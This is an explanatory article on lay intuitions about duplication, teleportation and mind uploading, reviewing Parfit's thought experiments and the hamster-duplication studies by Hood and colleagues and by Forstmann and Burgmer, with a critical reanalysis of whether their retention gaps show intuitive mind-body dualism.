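# Folk intuitions about duplication, teleportation and mind uploading

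## The imagined cases and the questions asked about them

Folk intuitions about duplication, teleportation and mind uploading are the judgments that people with no training in philosophy make about imaginary procedures that copy a person, send a person somewhere by radio, or turn a person's mind into software. Psychologists and experimental philosophers (philosophers who run surveys and experiments on ordinary judgment) collect these judgments by telling participants a short story about such a procedure and asking what came out at the end. Some researchers want to know what people think makes someone the same individual over time. Others study how people understand the mind, including whether they treat it as part of the body, which a good enough machine would copy along with the rest, or as something that copying the body would miss.

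One claim in this literature is that people are intuitive dualists. On this view, they reason as if minds were separate from bodies, whatever they say they believe, and so they deny that a copy has the original's mind. Whether participants' answers support this claim depends a good deal on which procedure they pictured and which question they thought they were answering.

### Four procedures

Duplication makes a second, physically identical being while the original remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that reads the complete physical condition of someone who steps into its "in" box and assembles a perfect duplicate in its "out" box. After a moment of unconsciousness, two beings wake up. The boxes look the same from inside and both beings have the same apparent memories, so each concludes that he or she is the one who stepped in, although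 one of them is mistaken and has no way of finding out.

Teleportation destroys or takes apart the original and produces one being elsewhere. The best-known version comes from *Reasons and Persons* by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). A traveller on Earth presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. The record travels to Mars by radio in three minutes, and a machine there builds an exact copy of his brain and body out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller pressed the button, a man wakes up on Mars. He seems to remember the traveller's whole life and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

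A story could have the machine take the body apart and put the same atoms back together at the far end, instead of using new matter, and this could well change people's answers. Parfit mentions Christians who believe that God could resurrect them by reassembling their old matter, and he compares this to reassembling a gold watch that lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. Most owners would say they got their own watch back.

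Mind uploading reproduces a person's brain functions as software on a computer. In Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), a salesman in a hospital offers a dying patient the usual procedure, which is to scan the brain, extract all the information in it, load this onto a server and run it there after the body has died. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), uses "emulation" only for a model that behaves like a brain because it has the same internal causal workings, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. Uploading stories are about emulation,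 so a participant who pictures the diary model is judging a different case.

Uploading by scanning can leave one being or two, depending on whether the scan destroys the brain. Current methods of mapping brain tissue down to single synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) require a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically and cut into ultrathin slices. An imagined case can instead use a harmless scanner, which leaves both the original person and the running software.

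Some cases describe uploading as a gradual replacement. Surgeons swap a single brain cell for an artificial part that does the same job, then swap the next, until no living brain tissue remains. The patient may be awake throughout, and nobody ever switches the brain off. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) retells the ancient model for this case, the ship of Theseus, in which shipwrights replace the planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by imagining that somebody collects the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them, so that two ships could be the original. The brain version usually has no second candidate, because nobody keeps the discarded cells.

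| Procedure | Beings afterwards | What stays the same | Material | Continuity in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two | The whole physical structure | Original keeps its matter; copy consists of new matter | Unbroken for the original; the copy starts from nothing |
| Teleportation | One | The whole physical structure | New matter, or in some versions the old matter reassembled | Broken |
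| Uploading by scanning | One if the scan destroys the brain, otherwise two | The organisation of the brain's activity | Computer hardware | Broken for the upload; unbroken for an original who survives the scan |
| Gradual replacement | One | The organisation of the brain's activity, at every step | Artificial parts, a little more of them each time | Unbroken |

The largest brain map to date, which Google Research announced in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*, is of a male fruit fly. When enthusiasts connected it to video games, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The human cases remain imaginary, because the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons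 and colleagues (2025).

### From Locke's cobbler to the questionnaire

Philosophers invented these stories to separate things that go together in ordinary life. In the seventeenth century John Locke imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler, and asked which of the two men this now was. His general answer was that anyone who is conscious of a past life in another body is the person who lived it. He had a practical reason to care, because he used "person" as a forensic term, one that connects people with the actions for which others may punish or reward them.

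Parfit's teleporter case depends on the distinction between qualitative identity, or exact similarity, and numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. He explains it with billiard balls. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If he paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is numerically identical to the ball he painted. The traveller and the man on Mars are exactly alike, but whether they are numerically identical is disputed. Some readers think the teleporter is a fast way of travelling, and others think it is a way of dying.

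In Parfit's next version of the story, a new scanner leaves the traveller's brain and body intact but damages his heart, and he learns that he has a few days to live. He calls Mars and talks to his replica, who consoles him. The replica loves the traveller's wife, will help look after the children, and has all the intentions needed to finish the traveller's unfinished book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, and here he thinks it clear that the replica is someone else, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

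This is a problem for anyone who thought of the ordinary teleporter as transport, because the man on Mars came into being in the same way in both stories, and the only change is that the man on Earth is still alive for a while. It also shows that when there are two results, A and B, the original logically cannot be numerically identical with both, however good the copies. If it were, A and B would be one individual, but they are two. Parfit concluded that numerical identity matters less than people suppose, and that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival.

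Parfit says that Wittgenstein would have expected to learn little from such cases, and he quotes W. V. Quine's complaint that using them assumes our words have more force than our past needs gave them. Parfit replies that most people react to the cases with strong beliefs, and that these beliefs are about themselves, not about words. In a later essay, *The Unimportance of Identity*, he specifies that the method can discover "not what the truth is, but what we believe."

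When a claim is about what "we" believe, it is reasonable to ask who "we" includes. Woike and colleagues repeat a warning by the philosophers Livengood and Machery that philosophers cannot safely assume everyone else shares their intuitions, and should check. Robert Nozick's work gives them another reason to survey people. He held that a later being can be the original person only if it is the "closest continuer", meaning the closest of all the later beings with some claim to be the original. He denied that there is one correct measure of closeness for persons, and thought that how much weight someone gives to body, memory or character helps determine who that person is. If he was right, survey data are part of the answer to whether a later being is the original, and even if he was wrong, they are evidence about how people assign blame, property and inheritance, which all depend on tracking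 who is who.

### Five questions about the result

A researcher who has told one of these stories can ask at least five different things about it:

1. Does the resulting being have a mind at all?
2. Does it have the original's memories, beliefs and feelings?
3. Is it the same individual as the original?
4. Is it conscious, in the sense that it feels anything from the inside?
5. Is it morally acceptable to carry out the procedure?

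Studies often combine these questions, but one person can answer them differently. For example, the mathematical neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper is one of six researchers whose opinions appear in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a page from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT. She allows that a very detailed simulation of a human brain could in theory be conscious, although she is sceptical and doubts that anyone could measure it. However, she does not think she would be "alive in a meaningful sense" if she existed only as thoughts on a computer. She also calls it impractical and selfish to put effort into digital immortality instead of into the Earth's ecosystems. If a survey asked her only whether uploading works, she would probably answer no, and the results would omit her view that a simulation could in theory be conscious.

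The wording of a question can also determine the answer. The word "remember" is troublesome because, on an old argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people can remember only their own experiences. A participant who says that a duplicate does not remember the original's wedding may be describing the duplicate's mind, if she thinks its head contains no trace of the day. She may instead be making a judgment about numerical identity, if she thinks the trace is there, vivid and accurate, but the duplicate cannot be remembering the wedding because it was not at it. Philosophers invented the term "quasi-memory", which means memory without the requirement that the experience was one's own, to avoid this problem, but the term is unsuitable for a questionnaire.

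"Same person" has a similar fault. When people say that a friend is no longer the same person after a bad accident, they mean that her character has changed, not that she has died and been replaced by someone else. Psychologists tend to use "identity" for this sense, the kind of person someone is or wants to be, while philosophers mean numerical identity.

Asking whether an upload has a mind is different from asking whether it is conscious. A participant could agree that it knows things, makes plans and holds opinions, but deny that it ever feels pain. Philosophers have taken this separation to its extreme by imagining a zombie, a being that is physically identical to a conscious one and behaves the same way but has no consciousness.

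### What four positions predict for an exact copy

Substance dualism is the view that the mind is a non-physical thing distinct from the body. *Dualism and Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a "substance" here is something that could exist on its own, so substance dualists think it at least possible for a mind to exist without its body. Property dualists hold the milder view that mental properties, such as being in pain, differ in some significant way from physical ones. According to Zimmerman's *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, they can still accept that a person is an entirely material object. A property dualist who thinks that the same brain activity always brings the same experience will expect an exact copy of a person to be conscious.

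Physicalism is the view that everything mental is physical, so an exact physical copy has the same kind of mind. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised, regardless of its substrate, the material it is made of. Gäb illustrates this with the sentence "Roses are red", which carries the same information in ink, speech or Morse code. Physicalists and functionalists can agree about a flesh-and-blood duplicate but disagree about an upload, because a physicalist may believe that only living tissue can have a mind.

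Psychologists use "essentialism" to mean the tendency to think that a thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is. People can think this way without having worked out a theory. What an essentialist expects of a copy depends on whether they think this nature lies in the physical make-up, which the machine copies, or in something like origin and history, which it cannot copy.

| Position | Does an exact physical copy have a mind? | Does it have the original's memories and feelings? | Is it the same individual? |
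|---|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | Only if a non-physical mind joins the new body | Copying the body does not guarantee it | Only if the original's own mind moves across |
| Physicalism | Yes | Yes, or at least states exactly like them | Left open |
| Functionalism | Yes, because the organisation is the same | Yes, or at least states exactly like them | Left open |
| Essentialism | Yes, if the inner nature of a minded being is in its physical make-up | Depends on whether they belong to an inner nature that the machine cannot copy | No, if each individual has an inner nature of its own |

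The answers in the substance dualist's row are less fixed than the debate about intuitive dualism sometimes assumes. Someone who believes in souls may think that every living human body receives one, so the duplicate would have its own mind. If they also think that the brain stores memories, the duplicate would have the original's memories too. Conversely, a participant could hold any of the four positions, or Parfit's view, and say that the duplicate is a different individual.

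The column about memories and feelings therefore provides most of the evidence. A physicalist has no reason to think that a perfect copy would keep a scar but lose a memory. Someone who thinks so treats the mind as harder to copy than the body. Experimenters, including a team that showed children a machine for duplicating hamsters, have looked for this difference by asking about both bodily and mental properties.

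## Which properties a duplicate is thought to keep

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom reported five studies in which 5- and 6-year-olds watched a machine appear to copy a live hamster. Hood explained in HuffPost that the team staged the duplication because young children are not good at answering thought experiments. He took the idea from *The Prestige*, a story about a magician who copies himself on stage.

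### The hamster in the box

The machine consisted of two metal boxes with dials, lights and switches. The experimenter showed that both were empty, put a toy in the first, closed the door and switched the machine on. A few seconds later the second box buzzed by itself, and the experimenter opened the doors to reveal an identical toy in each. Hood said in an interview on the psychology podcast *You Are Not So Smart* that somebody behind the boxes was feeding in the second object. The children did not suspect this and thought the machine was a sort of photocopier for objects.

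After several demonstrations, the children met the hamster. The experimenter told each child three hidden facts about its body: it had a swallowed marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. To give the hamster memories, the experimenter whispered the child's name into its ear and showed it a picture the child had just drawn, and the child tickled it. Then the hamster went into the first box, the machine ran again, and the doors opened to reveal two hamsters, which were in fact siblings. The experimenter asked whether each hamster had the marble, the blue heart and the broken tooth, and whether it remembered the name, the picture and the tickling.

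All six properties were invisible, so children could not answer any of the questions by looking. The marble is a useful comparison because, like the memories, it was left over from something that had happened only to the first hamster. A child who reasoned only that the second hamster had not been there at the time should have denied it the marble as well as the memories.

In the first study, the children credited the second hamster with more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. How many children made this distinction is less certain, because popular accounts give round figures that do not quite agree. Hood wrote in HuffPost that a third of the children thought the machine had failed and gave the second hamster none of the original's properties. You Are Not So Smart's *The Self Illusion* (2012) reports that the rest were evenly split between those who thought the machine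 had copied everything and those who thought it had copied only the physical properties. On those figures, two-thirds of the children denied that the second hamster had the memories. Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early* puts this share at about half. The accounts may describe different studies. If the thirds are roughly right, the average difference between physical properties and memories comes from a minority of the children, because those who accepted or rejected all six properties add nothing to it.

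Study 2 compared the hamster with a digital camera. The experimenters told the children that the camera contained photos, which corresponded to the hamster's memories, and blue batteries, which corresponded to its blue heart. Most children thought the machine had copied everything in the camera, including the photos, and overall they judged the hamster's memories less likely to carry over than the events the camera had captured. Hood uses this result to answer the complaint that the main finding is unsurprising because only the first hamster had lived through the events. Only the first camera had taken the pictures, but most children still thought the second one contained them. However, the comparison changes several things at once, since a camera is a manufactured object and many 5-year-olds will have seen an adult copy a photo.

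Hood and colleagues used Studies 3 and 4 to rule out simpler explanations of the children's answers that do not involve ideas about minds. In Study 5 they gave the original hamster a name, and the children were even less likely to think that the duplicate had its memories. According to Scientific American, the name was Dax, and about 70% of the children doubted that the mental traits had carried over along with the physical ones. Hood suspects that the name led children to see the hamster as more human and more of an individual.

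The naming effect fits earlier experiments with the same kind of machine, which Hood described in *Essentialism* (2012), a talk for the website Edge. He and Paul Bloom found that children were happy to have ordinary toys copied but were much more reluctant to accept a duplicate of a blanket or teddy bear they were attached to. A blanket has no memories to lose, so children can evidently find a copy unsatisfactory for reasons unrelated to minds. A similar feeling that some individuals are irreplaceable probably had some influence on children's answers about Dax. It would not easily explain why they treated the marble and the memories differently, though, because a general dislike of substitutes should have made them less likely to attribute either one to the duplicate.

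Hood and colleagues concluded only that their studies are "consistent with the view" that young children think some mental properties are distinct from physical ones. All the mental properties they tested were memories of particular events, and they did not ask about the hamster's fears, habits or skills.

### Jimmy and Bert

Two psychologists at the University of Cologne, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), turned the duplication trick into a questionnaire for adults. In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, they asked participants to imagine a future device with two chambers. A computer scans every atom of whatever is in the first chamber and stores the information. The device then rebuilds the object in the second chamber, molecule for molecule, from basic chemical elements. Participants read that the device makes a "100% identical copy" and has a success rate of 100%, and they saw a picture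 of how it works. After some successful trials with solid objects, the scientists in the story put a laboratory hamster called Jimmy into the first chamber. One second later, a perfect duplicate, called Bert in the story, appears in the second.

Participants read twelve facts about Jimmy, six about his body and six about his mind. The physical facts included a dark spot in his fur, a scar on his back, a limp, a current case of flu, one fact about his brain and one about his eye. The mental facts included that he fears a cruel lab intern, feels at home in the lab, reacts to his name and vividly remembers his sister. This is a wider range than the children's three memories, and it partly avoids the problem with the word "remember", since a hamster can fear an intern without remembering anything in the strict sense.

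Participants rated how far each of the twelve facts (still) applied to each hamster, on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("definitely yes"). A retention rating is a judgment of how far one of the original's properties applies to the being that comes out of the procedure. Forstmann and Burgmer averaged the six physical ratings and the six mental ratings separately for each hamster.

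In Study 1a, 98 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They gave the duplicate an average of 5.77 for physical properties and 3.91 for mental ones. The original hamster received about 6.7 for both. The duplicate's physical ratings were therefore 0.93 below the original's and its mental ratings were 2.85 below. The retention gap is the amount by which people judge mental properties to be lost more than physical ones:

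retention gap = (original's mental rating − duplicate's mental rating) − (original's physical rating − duplicate's physical rating)

The gap for Jimmy and Bert is 2.85 − 0.93 = 1.92 points, nearly a third of the six points between the ends of the scale.

Participants rated Jimmy, the original, as well as Bert, the duplicate, because they may believe the procedure also changes the original. If they thought the scan frightened Jimmy badly enough to disrupt his mind, low mental ratings for Bert would not be evidence about copying. Subtracting Bert's ratings from Jimmy's removes any change that people expect in both animals. The subtraction made almost no difference here, because participants thought Jimmy kept practically everything.

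Forstmann and Burgmer also checked whether participants' answers fit their division into physical and mental facts. A factor analysis, which groups items whose answers tend to vary together, separated the six mental items from the six physical ones. The two groups were still moderately correlated, at 0.40, so a participant who doubted that Bert had the scar was also somewhat more likely to doubt that he had the fear.

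### Taking the names away

Because naming had mattered to the children, Forstmann and Burgmer repeated the study with 58 new participants (Study 1b) and called the animals only "the original hamster" and "the duplicate hamster". The physical loss was 1.01 and the mental loss was 2.09, a retention gap of 1.08.

Forstmann and Burgmer found a gap between physical and mental retention whether or not the animal had a proper name, and their summary describes the gap as "unrelated" to naming. But the size of the gap differed between the two groups, at 1.08 in one and 1.92 in the other. The published t values allow a rough test of whether this difference is due to chance. Dividing each gap by its t value gives its standard error (a measure of how far a result would typically vary from sample to sample), and the two standard errors are about 0.18 and 0.25. The difference of 0.84 between the gaps is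 therefore about 2.7 times its own standard error, which chance alone would seldom produce. The two groups took part in separate studies and may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with what Hood and colleagues found in children.

One item may have contributed to the difference between the studies. Jimmy reacts when someone calls his name, but Bert was given his name only a second ago, so a participant could reasonably doubt that he reacts to it, however good the copy is. Lowering the rating on one of the six mental items from 7 to 1 lowers their average by a full point. Few participants are likely to have answered so extremely, but even a smaller fall would account for some of the difference.

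### A scientist and a robot

For Study 1c, Forstmann and Burgmer wrote two more versions without names, one about a human scientist and one about a robot, and randomly assigned 122 participants to them. They adapted the twelve facts as closely as they could. For example, the hamster could find his way through a complex maze in under ten seconds, while the scientist could solve a Rubik's Cube in under sixty seconds and the robot's program solved a complex mathematical puzzle in under ten milliseconds.

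The robot was a control for two more mundane explanations of the gap. Participants might have felt that they ought to answer differently about a duplicate, or the mental facts might have seemed harder to copy because they were more complicated than the physical ones. Either tendency should have affected answers about the robot too. In a preliminary survey of 80 people, 95% said that the scientist had a mind and 23% said that the robot had one, while large majorities agreed that both had a physical body.

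The table below gives the averages for all four versions. For the robot, the "mental" columns refer to its computational properties.

| What the device copied | Participants | Duplicate's physical rating | Duplicate's mental rating | Physical loss | Mental loss | Retention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster with a name (1a) | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 0.93 | 2.85 | 1.92 |
| Hamster without a name (1b) | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 | 1.01 | 2.09 | 1.08 |
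| Human scientist (1c) | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Robot (1c) | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

Participants thought that the duplicate robot had lost a little of everything, but no more of its programming than of its body. They thought that the scientist's duplicate had lost about twice as much mentally as physically. The difference between the two versions was small but statistically significant (p = .011). So the adults treated the robot's abilities much as the children had treated the photos in the camera, as something copied along with the hardware. A general tendency to rate duplicates lower is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. However, the robot, like the camera, differs from the living being in more than one respect, and about a quarter of people in the preliminary survey thought that it had a mind.

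The gap for the scientist was only about a tenth of the length of the scale. It was about half as large as the gap for the unnamed hamster, which is the fairest comparison, although one might expect people to be more protective of a human mind. By the same rough test as before, the difference of 0.51 is only about 1.8 times its standard error and could well be chance. It also depends on measuring the gap by subtraction, because participants were more confident in the copy of the scientist altogether, and the mental loss was about twice the physical loss in both cases (2.09 against 1.01 for the hamster and 1.05 against 0.48 for the scientist).

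Participants rated the original scientist lower on mental properties (5.98) than on physical ones (6.74), even though all that happens to him in the story is that a computer scans him. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that people saw him as aware of the procedure and its implications, and thought this might have changed his thoughts and feelings. Participants may also have doubted some of the facts from the start, which can't be ruled out because nobody rated the scientist before the duplication. In either case, the subtraction is necessary because the duplicate's mental rating was 1.34 points below his physical rating, and more than half of that difference was already there in the original.

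Forstmann and Burgmer used Jimmy the hamster again in the rest of their studies, which include experiments on mental load, intuitive thinking and teleportation. They explained that the hamster version captured the effect more clearly and that a human duplicate might make participants think of immortal souls. Both reasons are sensible, but as a result most of the article's evidence comes from a story about an animal. Only the 67 people who read about the scientist judged the duplication of a human being.

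### Undecided on average

A retention gap compares two losses, so a large one does not mean that participants thought the duplicate had no mind, or none of the original's mental properties. On average they gave Bert 3.91, almost exactly "undecided". They gave the unnamed duplicate hamster 4.45 and the duplicate scientist 4.92, both on the "yes" side of the scale. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, an article on the same family of intuitions, states in its introduction that people expect a replica of someone's body to preserve a scar but not the person's knowledge and beliefs. That would be too strong a description of Forstmann and Burgmer's participants.

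The average rating of Bert's mental properties reflects disagreement between participants rather than indecision in the typical participant, much as the podcast's thirds suggest for the children. The standard deviation, which measures how widely participants differed, was 1.88. Ratings spread evenly over the scale from 1 to 7 would have given about 1.7, so many participants must have been near the two ends, some confident that Bert had Jimmy's mental properties and others confident that he did not. Each participant's answers to the six mental items agreed very closely (a reliability coefficient of .95, where 1 is the maximum). Somebody who doubted that Bert remembered the sister, for example, tended to doubt that he feared the intern too. Participants disagreed less about the scientist, with a standard deviation of 1.40.

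### Participants who rated the bodies as identical

Participants who accepted the story's premise that the copy is 100% identical should have given both hamsters the same physical ratings, but only about 30% did so in Study 1a. The others may have doubted that such a device could work perfectly. This doubt could explain the retention gap even if participants had no special view of minds, because someone who expects small copying errors might also expect them to damage a memory more than a scar.

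Forstmann and Burgmer therefore looked separately at the 29 participants whose physical ratings were the same for Jimmy and Bert. Their physical loss was zero by definition, so their retention gap equals their mental loss, which averaged 1.15 points, significantly above zero (p = .002). The result held in a stricter group, about a quarter of the sample, who gave both hamsters the maximum rating for every physical property, including the one about the brain. So some people who accepted that Bert's body and brain were like Jimmy's still thought Bert lacked part of Jimmy's mind.

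These 29 participants had a much smaller gap than everyone else. Their average was 1.15, compared with 1.92 for all 98 people, so the average for the other 69 must have been about 2.2. People with doubts about the body tended to have a larger gap, as one would expect if distrust of the device explains some of it. Distrust of this kind is unlikely to explain all of it, because Forstmann and Burgmer also report that the difference in mental ratings remained when they controlled statistically for the difference in physical ratings.

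The subgroup has its own weaknesses, since it is small and was selected by its members' answers. The mental loss they attributed to the duplicate also varied widely, averaging 1.15 with a standard deviation of 1.78. Because the original's ratings were close to the top of the scale, hardly anyone can have rated the duplicate much higher, so the wide spread suggests that many of the 29 saw little or no mental loss and a few saw a lot.

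Forstmann and Burgmer raise the possibility that the physical ratings were also lower because some of the physical facts are not purely physical. A participant might think that a limp is partly a matter of habit or fear, in which case whatever lowered the mental ratings would also have lowered the rating for the limp. If so, the physical loss includes some mental loss, and subtracting it makes the retention gap look slightly smaller than it should.

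### Thoughts, emotions and actions

Forstmann and Burgmer averaged the mental facts, treating fear, skill and memory as one kind of thing, but later researchers have separated different kinds of mental traits. *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions* was an exploratory study that compared people who had injured themselves with people who had not. Participants thought a duplicate of a person's body was less likely to keep the person's thoughts than their emotions and actions. They also thought, on average, that mental traits were more likely to persist in a duplicate of the body than in an afterlife following the body's destruction.

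## Whether the gap between body and mind shows dualism

A retention gap is a pattern in people's ratings, and it takes an argument to get from the pattern to the claim that people are dualists. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The copy is physically identical to the original.
2. Participants accept that it is.
3. They still deny the copy some of the original's mental states.
4. Two physically identical bodies must share every state that depends only on their present physical make-up.
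5. So participants treat the missing mental states as non-physical.

Forstmann and Burgmer reason this way from Jimmy and Bert to the conclusion in their title. They think participants' dualism is closer to substance dualism than to property dualism, because a property dualist would expect an identical brain to come with the same mental states. Hood relies on the same principle in HuffPost, writing that if the mind is a product of the brain, two identical brains should produce two identical minds. Others have since repeated the inference. Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signaling*, concludes from the hamster studies that in children's understanding "memories and beliefs are not determined by the body", although the experimenters asked the children only about memories.

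The story describes the copy as physically identical to the original. On average, participants denied the copy some mental states, but their ratings varied so widely that this cannot be true of all of them, so the argument shows at most that some adults are intuitive dualists. Its main weaknesses are that it assumes participants accepted the copy as identical, and that it infers "non-physical" from "not fixed by the copy's present physical make-up".

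### Doubts about the machine

Even the participants who gave the two hamsters the same physical ratings thought, on average, that Bert had lost part of Jimmy's mind. This is good evidence that the gap isn't only due to a general distrust of the machine. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some participants trusted the machine to copy scars but not brains. Only one of the six physical facts concerned the brain, and a participant could give it the top rating while suspecting that the machine had missed the fine detail in which a brain stores a fear of an intern. That participant would be ignoring the story's claim that the machine scans every atom, but wouldn't be a dualist.

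Her suspicion is one version of the objection that mental facts seem more fragile than physical ones. The comparison with the robot only partly answers this objection, because people copy programs every day but have never seen anyone copy a brain. They could reasonably expect software to be copied intact and a hamster's fears to be damaged in the process.

*Public misconceptions about dyslexia*, an article about how intuitions on mind and body affect beliefs about a reading disorder, gives a different reply. If psychological traits simply confused people, they would give those traits low ratings in any strange story. But they rate them as the most likely to persist when the story moves the mind instead of the body, as when two people switch minds or a dead person enters an afterlife. These ratings rule out general confusion. They are little evidence on whether people think brains are too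 delicate to copy, because the stories don't involve copying a brain.

The children's answers may also reflect ignorance about what the brain does. Forstmann and Burgmer review research suggesting that young children know people need a brain to remember facts or do sums, but see it as a tool the person uses, and do not think it is responsible for pretending to be a kangaroo or loving a sibling. A child who has never connected the memory of a tickle with anything inside the head has no reason to expect a body-copying machine to copy that memory, and may have no opinion about whether memories are physical. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for adults who have heard of brain injuries and dementia.

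### What a copy can remember

If people can, strictly speaking, remember only their own experiences, a participant can agree that Bert's brain is exactly like Jimmy's and still answer that Bert does not remember the sister. Such a participant has understood the story and can be a physicalist.

The argument fails at its last step because remembering, in the strict sense, depends on a creature's history as well as its present make-up. So does being a genuine banknote. A forgery that matches a real note atom for atom is still a forgery because of where it was printed, and nobody concludes from this that genuineness is an immaterial substance.

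This objection is particularly serious for the hamster studies with children, because all three mental questions asked what the hamster remembered, while the physical questions asked what it had now. If the experimenter had asked whether the second hamster had ever swallowed a marble, "no" would have been a sensible answer even from a child who was sure there was one in its stomach. Hood's comparison with the camera does not answer the objection, because a camera can contain a photo that another camera took, but a hamster cannot, strictly speaking, remember another hamster's tickle. The comparison shows that children accept that the traces of an event can be copied, but not what they take "remember" to mean.

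The narrow version of the objection fails for the adults, who rated six mental facts of several sorts. If only the word "remembers" were causing trouble, the rating for Jimmy's sister should have dropped while the others stayed up. But the six ratings were closely correlated in Study 1a, and the average correlation between any two of them must have been about 0.76. The mental average also fell by 2.85 points, while a single item can lower it by at most one point.

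The arithmetic is less helpful for the human scientist. The mental loss was only 1.05 points, which a strict reading of one or two items could nearly produce, and the six ratings were less closely related (an average correlation of about 0.43). The word "remember" is therefore most plausible as an explanation of the gap for the scientist, the only human in the studies, and least plausible for the named hamster.

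There is also a wider version, which I think survives all of these controls.

Jimmy fears a particular intern who has been cruel to him, but Bert has never met her. The sister is Jimmy's, and an animal that has just come out of a machine arguably has no sister. Bert also has to feel at home in a lab where he arrived a second ago. Most of the physical facts, such as the spot in the fur, don't presuppose a particular past or relationship. The scar is an exception, since a scar is strictly the mark of a wound and Bert was never wounded. It would be useful to know whether participants denied Bert the scar more often than the spot, but Forstmann and Burgmer compare the two hamsters only on the averaged ratings, not fact by fact. A better questionnaire would ask whether Bert has an image of Jimmy's sister in his head, or whether he will flinch when the intern walks in.

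### One hamster or two

Calling one animal the original may itself suggest two individuals with two minds. Dropping the names Jimmy and Bert reduced the gap without removing it, but the phrases "the original hamster" and "the duplicate hamster" still describe two animals. Forstmann and Burgmer accept that only a story with a single animal can settle the matter, so in Study 4a the machine destroys Jimmy's body while building the new one. The 80 participants still rated his physical properties about one point higher than his mental ones (6.14 against 5.17).

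So the presence of a second hamster does not explain the whole gap, but it may explain much of it, because the corresponding gap for Bert in Study 1a was 1.86 points, nearly twice as large. The two studies had different participants, but the change in the gap between them is more than three times its standard error. This is a problem for the argument, since the new brain is an equally good copy whether or not the old one still exists.

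People who believe in souls can explain the change by saying that Jimmy's soul stays in his body while it is alive and moves to the duplicate when it dies. People who care about history can explain it too, because a lone hamster is easier to regard as Jimmy himself, and therefore as having his memories. The ratings are no better evidence for one explanation than for the other.

Researchers can avoid copies by asking people directly whether physical processes are enough for consciousness. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* describes a survey that asked the same questions about consciousness and digestion. Participants generally treated digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul gave less physicalist ones. Some people evidently hold the view that the argument attributes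 to them. But the survey covers only the beliefs people state, and Forstmann and Burgmer claim that even people who would deny dualism intuitively start from it.

### Whether dualism is the default answer

They reason that adults start with a dualist answer and then correct it with what they have learned about the brain. Correcting an intuition takes effort, so the gap should widen when people have less attention to spare or are in a mood to trust their instincts.

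In Study 2, participants memorised either "1234567" or "n63#m1Q" before reading about Jimmy and Bert. In Studies 3a and 3b, participants first wrote eight to ten sentences about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had led them in the right direction. The table gives the duplicate's average physical rating minus its average mental rating in each condition. For the original hamster, this difference did not vary between conditions. Cohen's d is the difference between the conditions divided by the standard deviation.

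| Study | Participants analysed | Condition meant to favour intuition | Comparison condition | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 American online workers | 1.77 (difficult string) | 0.90 (easy string) | 0.63 | .047 |
| 3a | 56 German students | 3.46 (wrote about intuition) | 1.99 (wrote about reasoning) | 0.77 | .007 |
| 3b | 108 German students | 3.39 (wrote about intuition) | 2.50 (wrote about reasoning) | 0.44 | .024 |

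All three results were in the predicted direction. In Study 3b, the writing task did not change participants' answers to direct questions about mind and body. Forstmann and Burgmer had expected this because they think people answer such questions from acquired knowledge.

But the samples are small. If the true effect is as large as the one in Study 3b, the largest of the three studies, a study needs about 80 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and none of the three had that many. On the same assumption, three studies of these sizes would all reach significance only about one time in ten. The true effect may be larger, but luck or unpublished failures could also explain why all three reached significance.

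Study 2's published statistics imply that 25 people had the difficult string and 48 the easy one. Forstmann and Burgmer excluded nobody, and assigning each participant by a fair coin toss would produce a split this uneven only about once in a hundred times. If some people closed the page when they saw the difficult string, "n63#m1Q", those who stayed may have differed from the easy-string group before they read about the hamsters.

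The results also fit poorly with Study 1a. Participants in that study had nothing to memorise, so they should resemble the people with the easy string. Instead, their gap of 1.86 is very close to the 1.77 of the people with the difficult string. The unusual result in Study 2 is the small gap among people who only had to remember "1234567", which the theory does not explain.

Studies 3a and 3b work only if the writing task changes how people think. The task comes from Shenhav, Rand and Greene (2012), who reported in *Divine intuition* that it affected belief in God. A registered replication in 2020 found no such effect. Its participants said they trusted intuition more after writing about it, but they performed no differently on a test of reflective thinking, so they may simply have noticed what the task was for.

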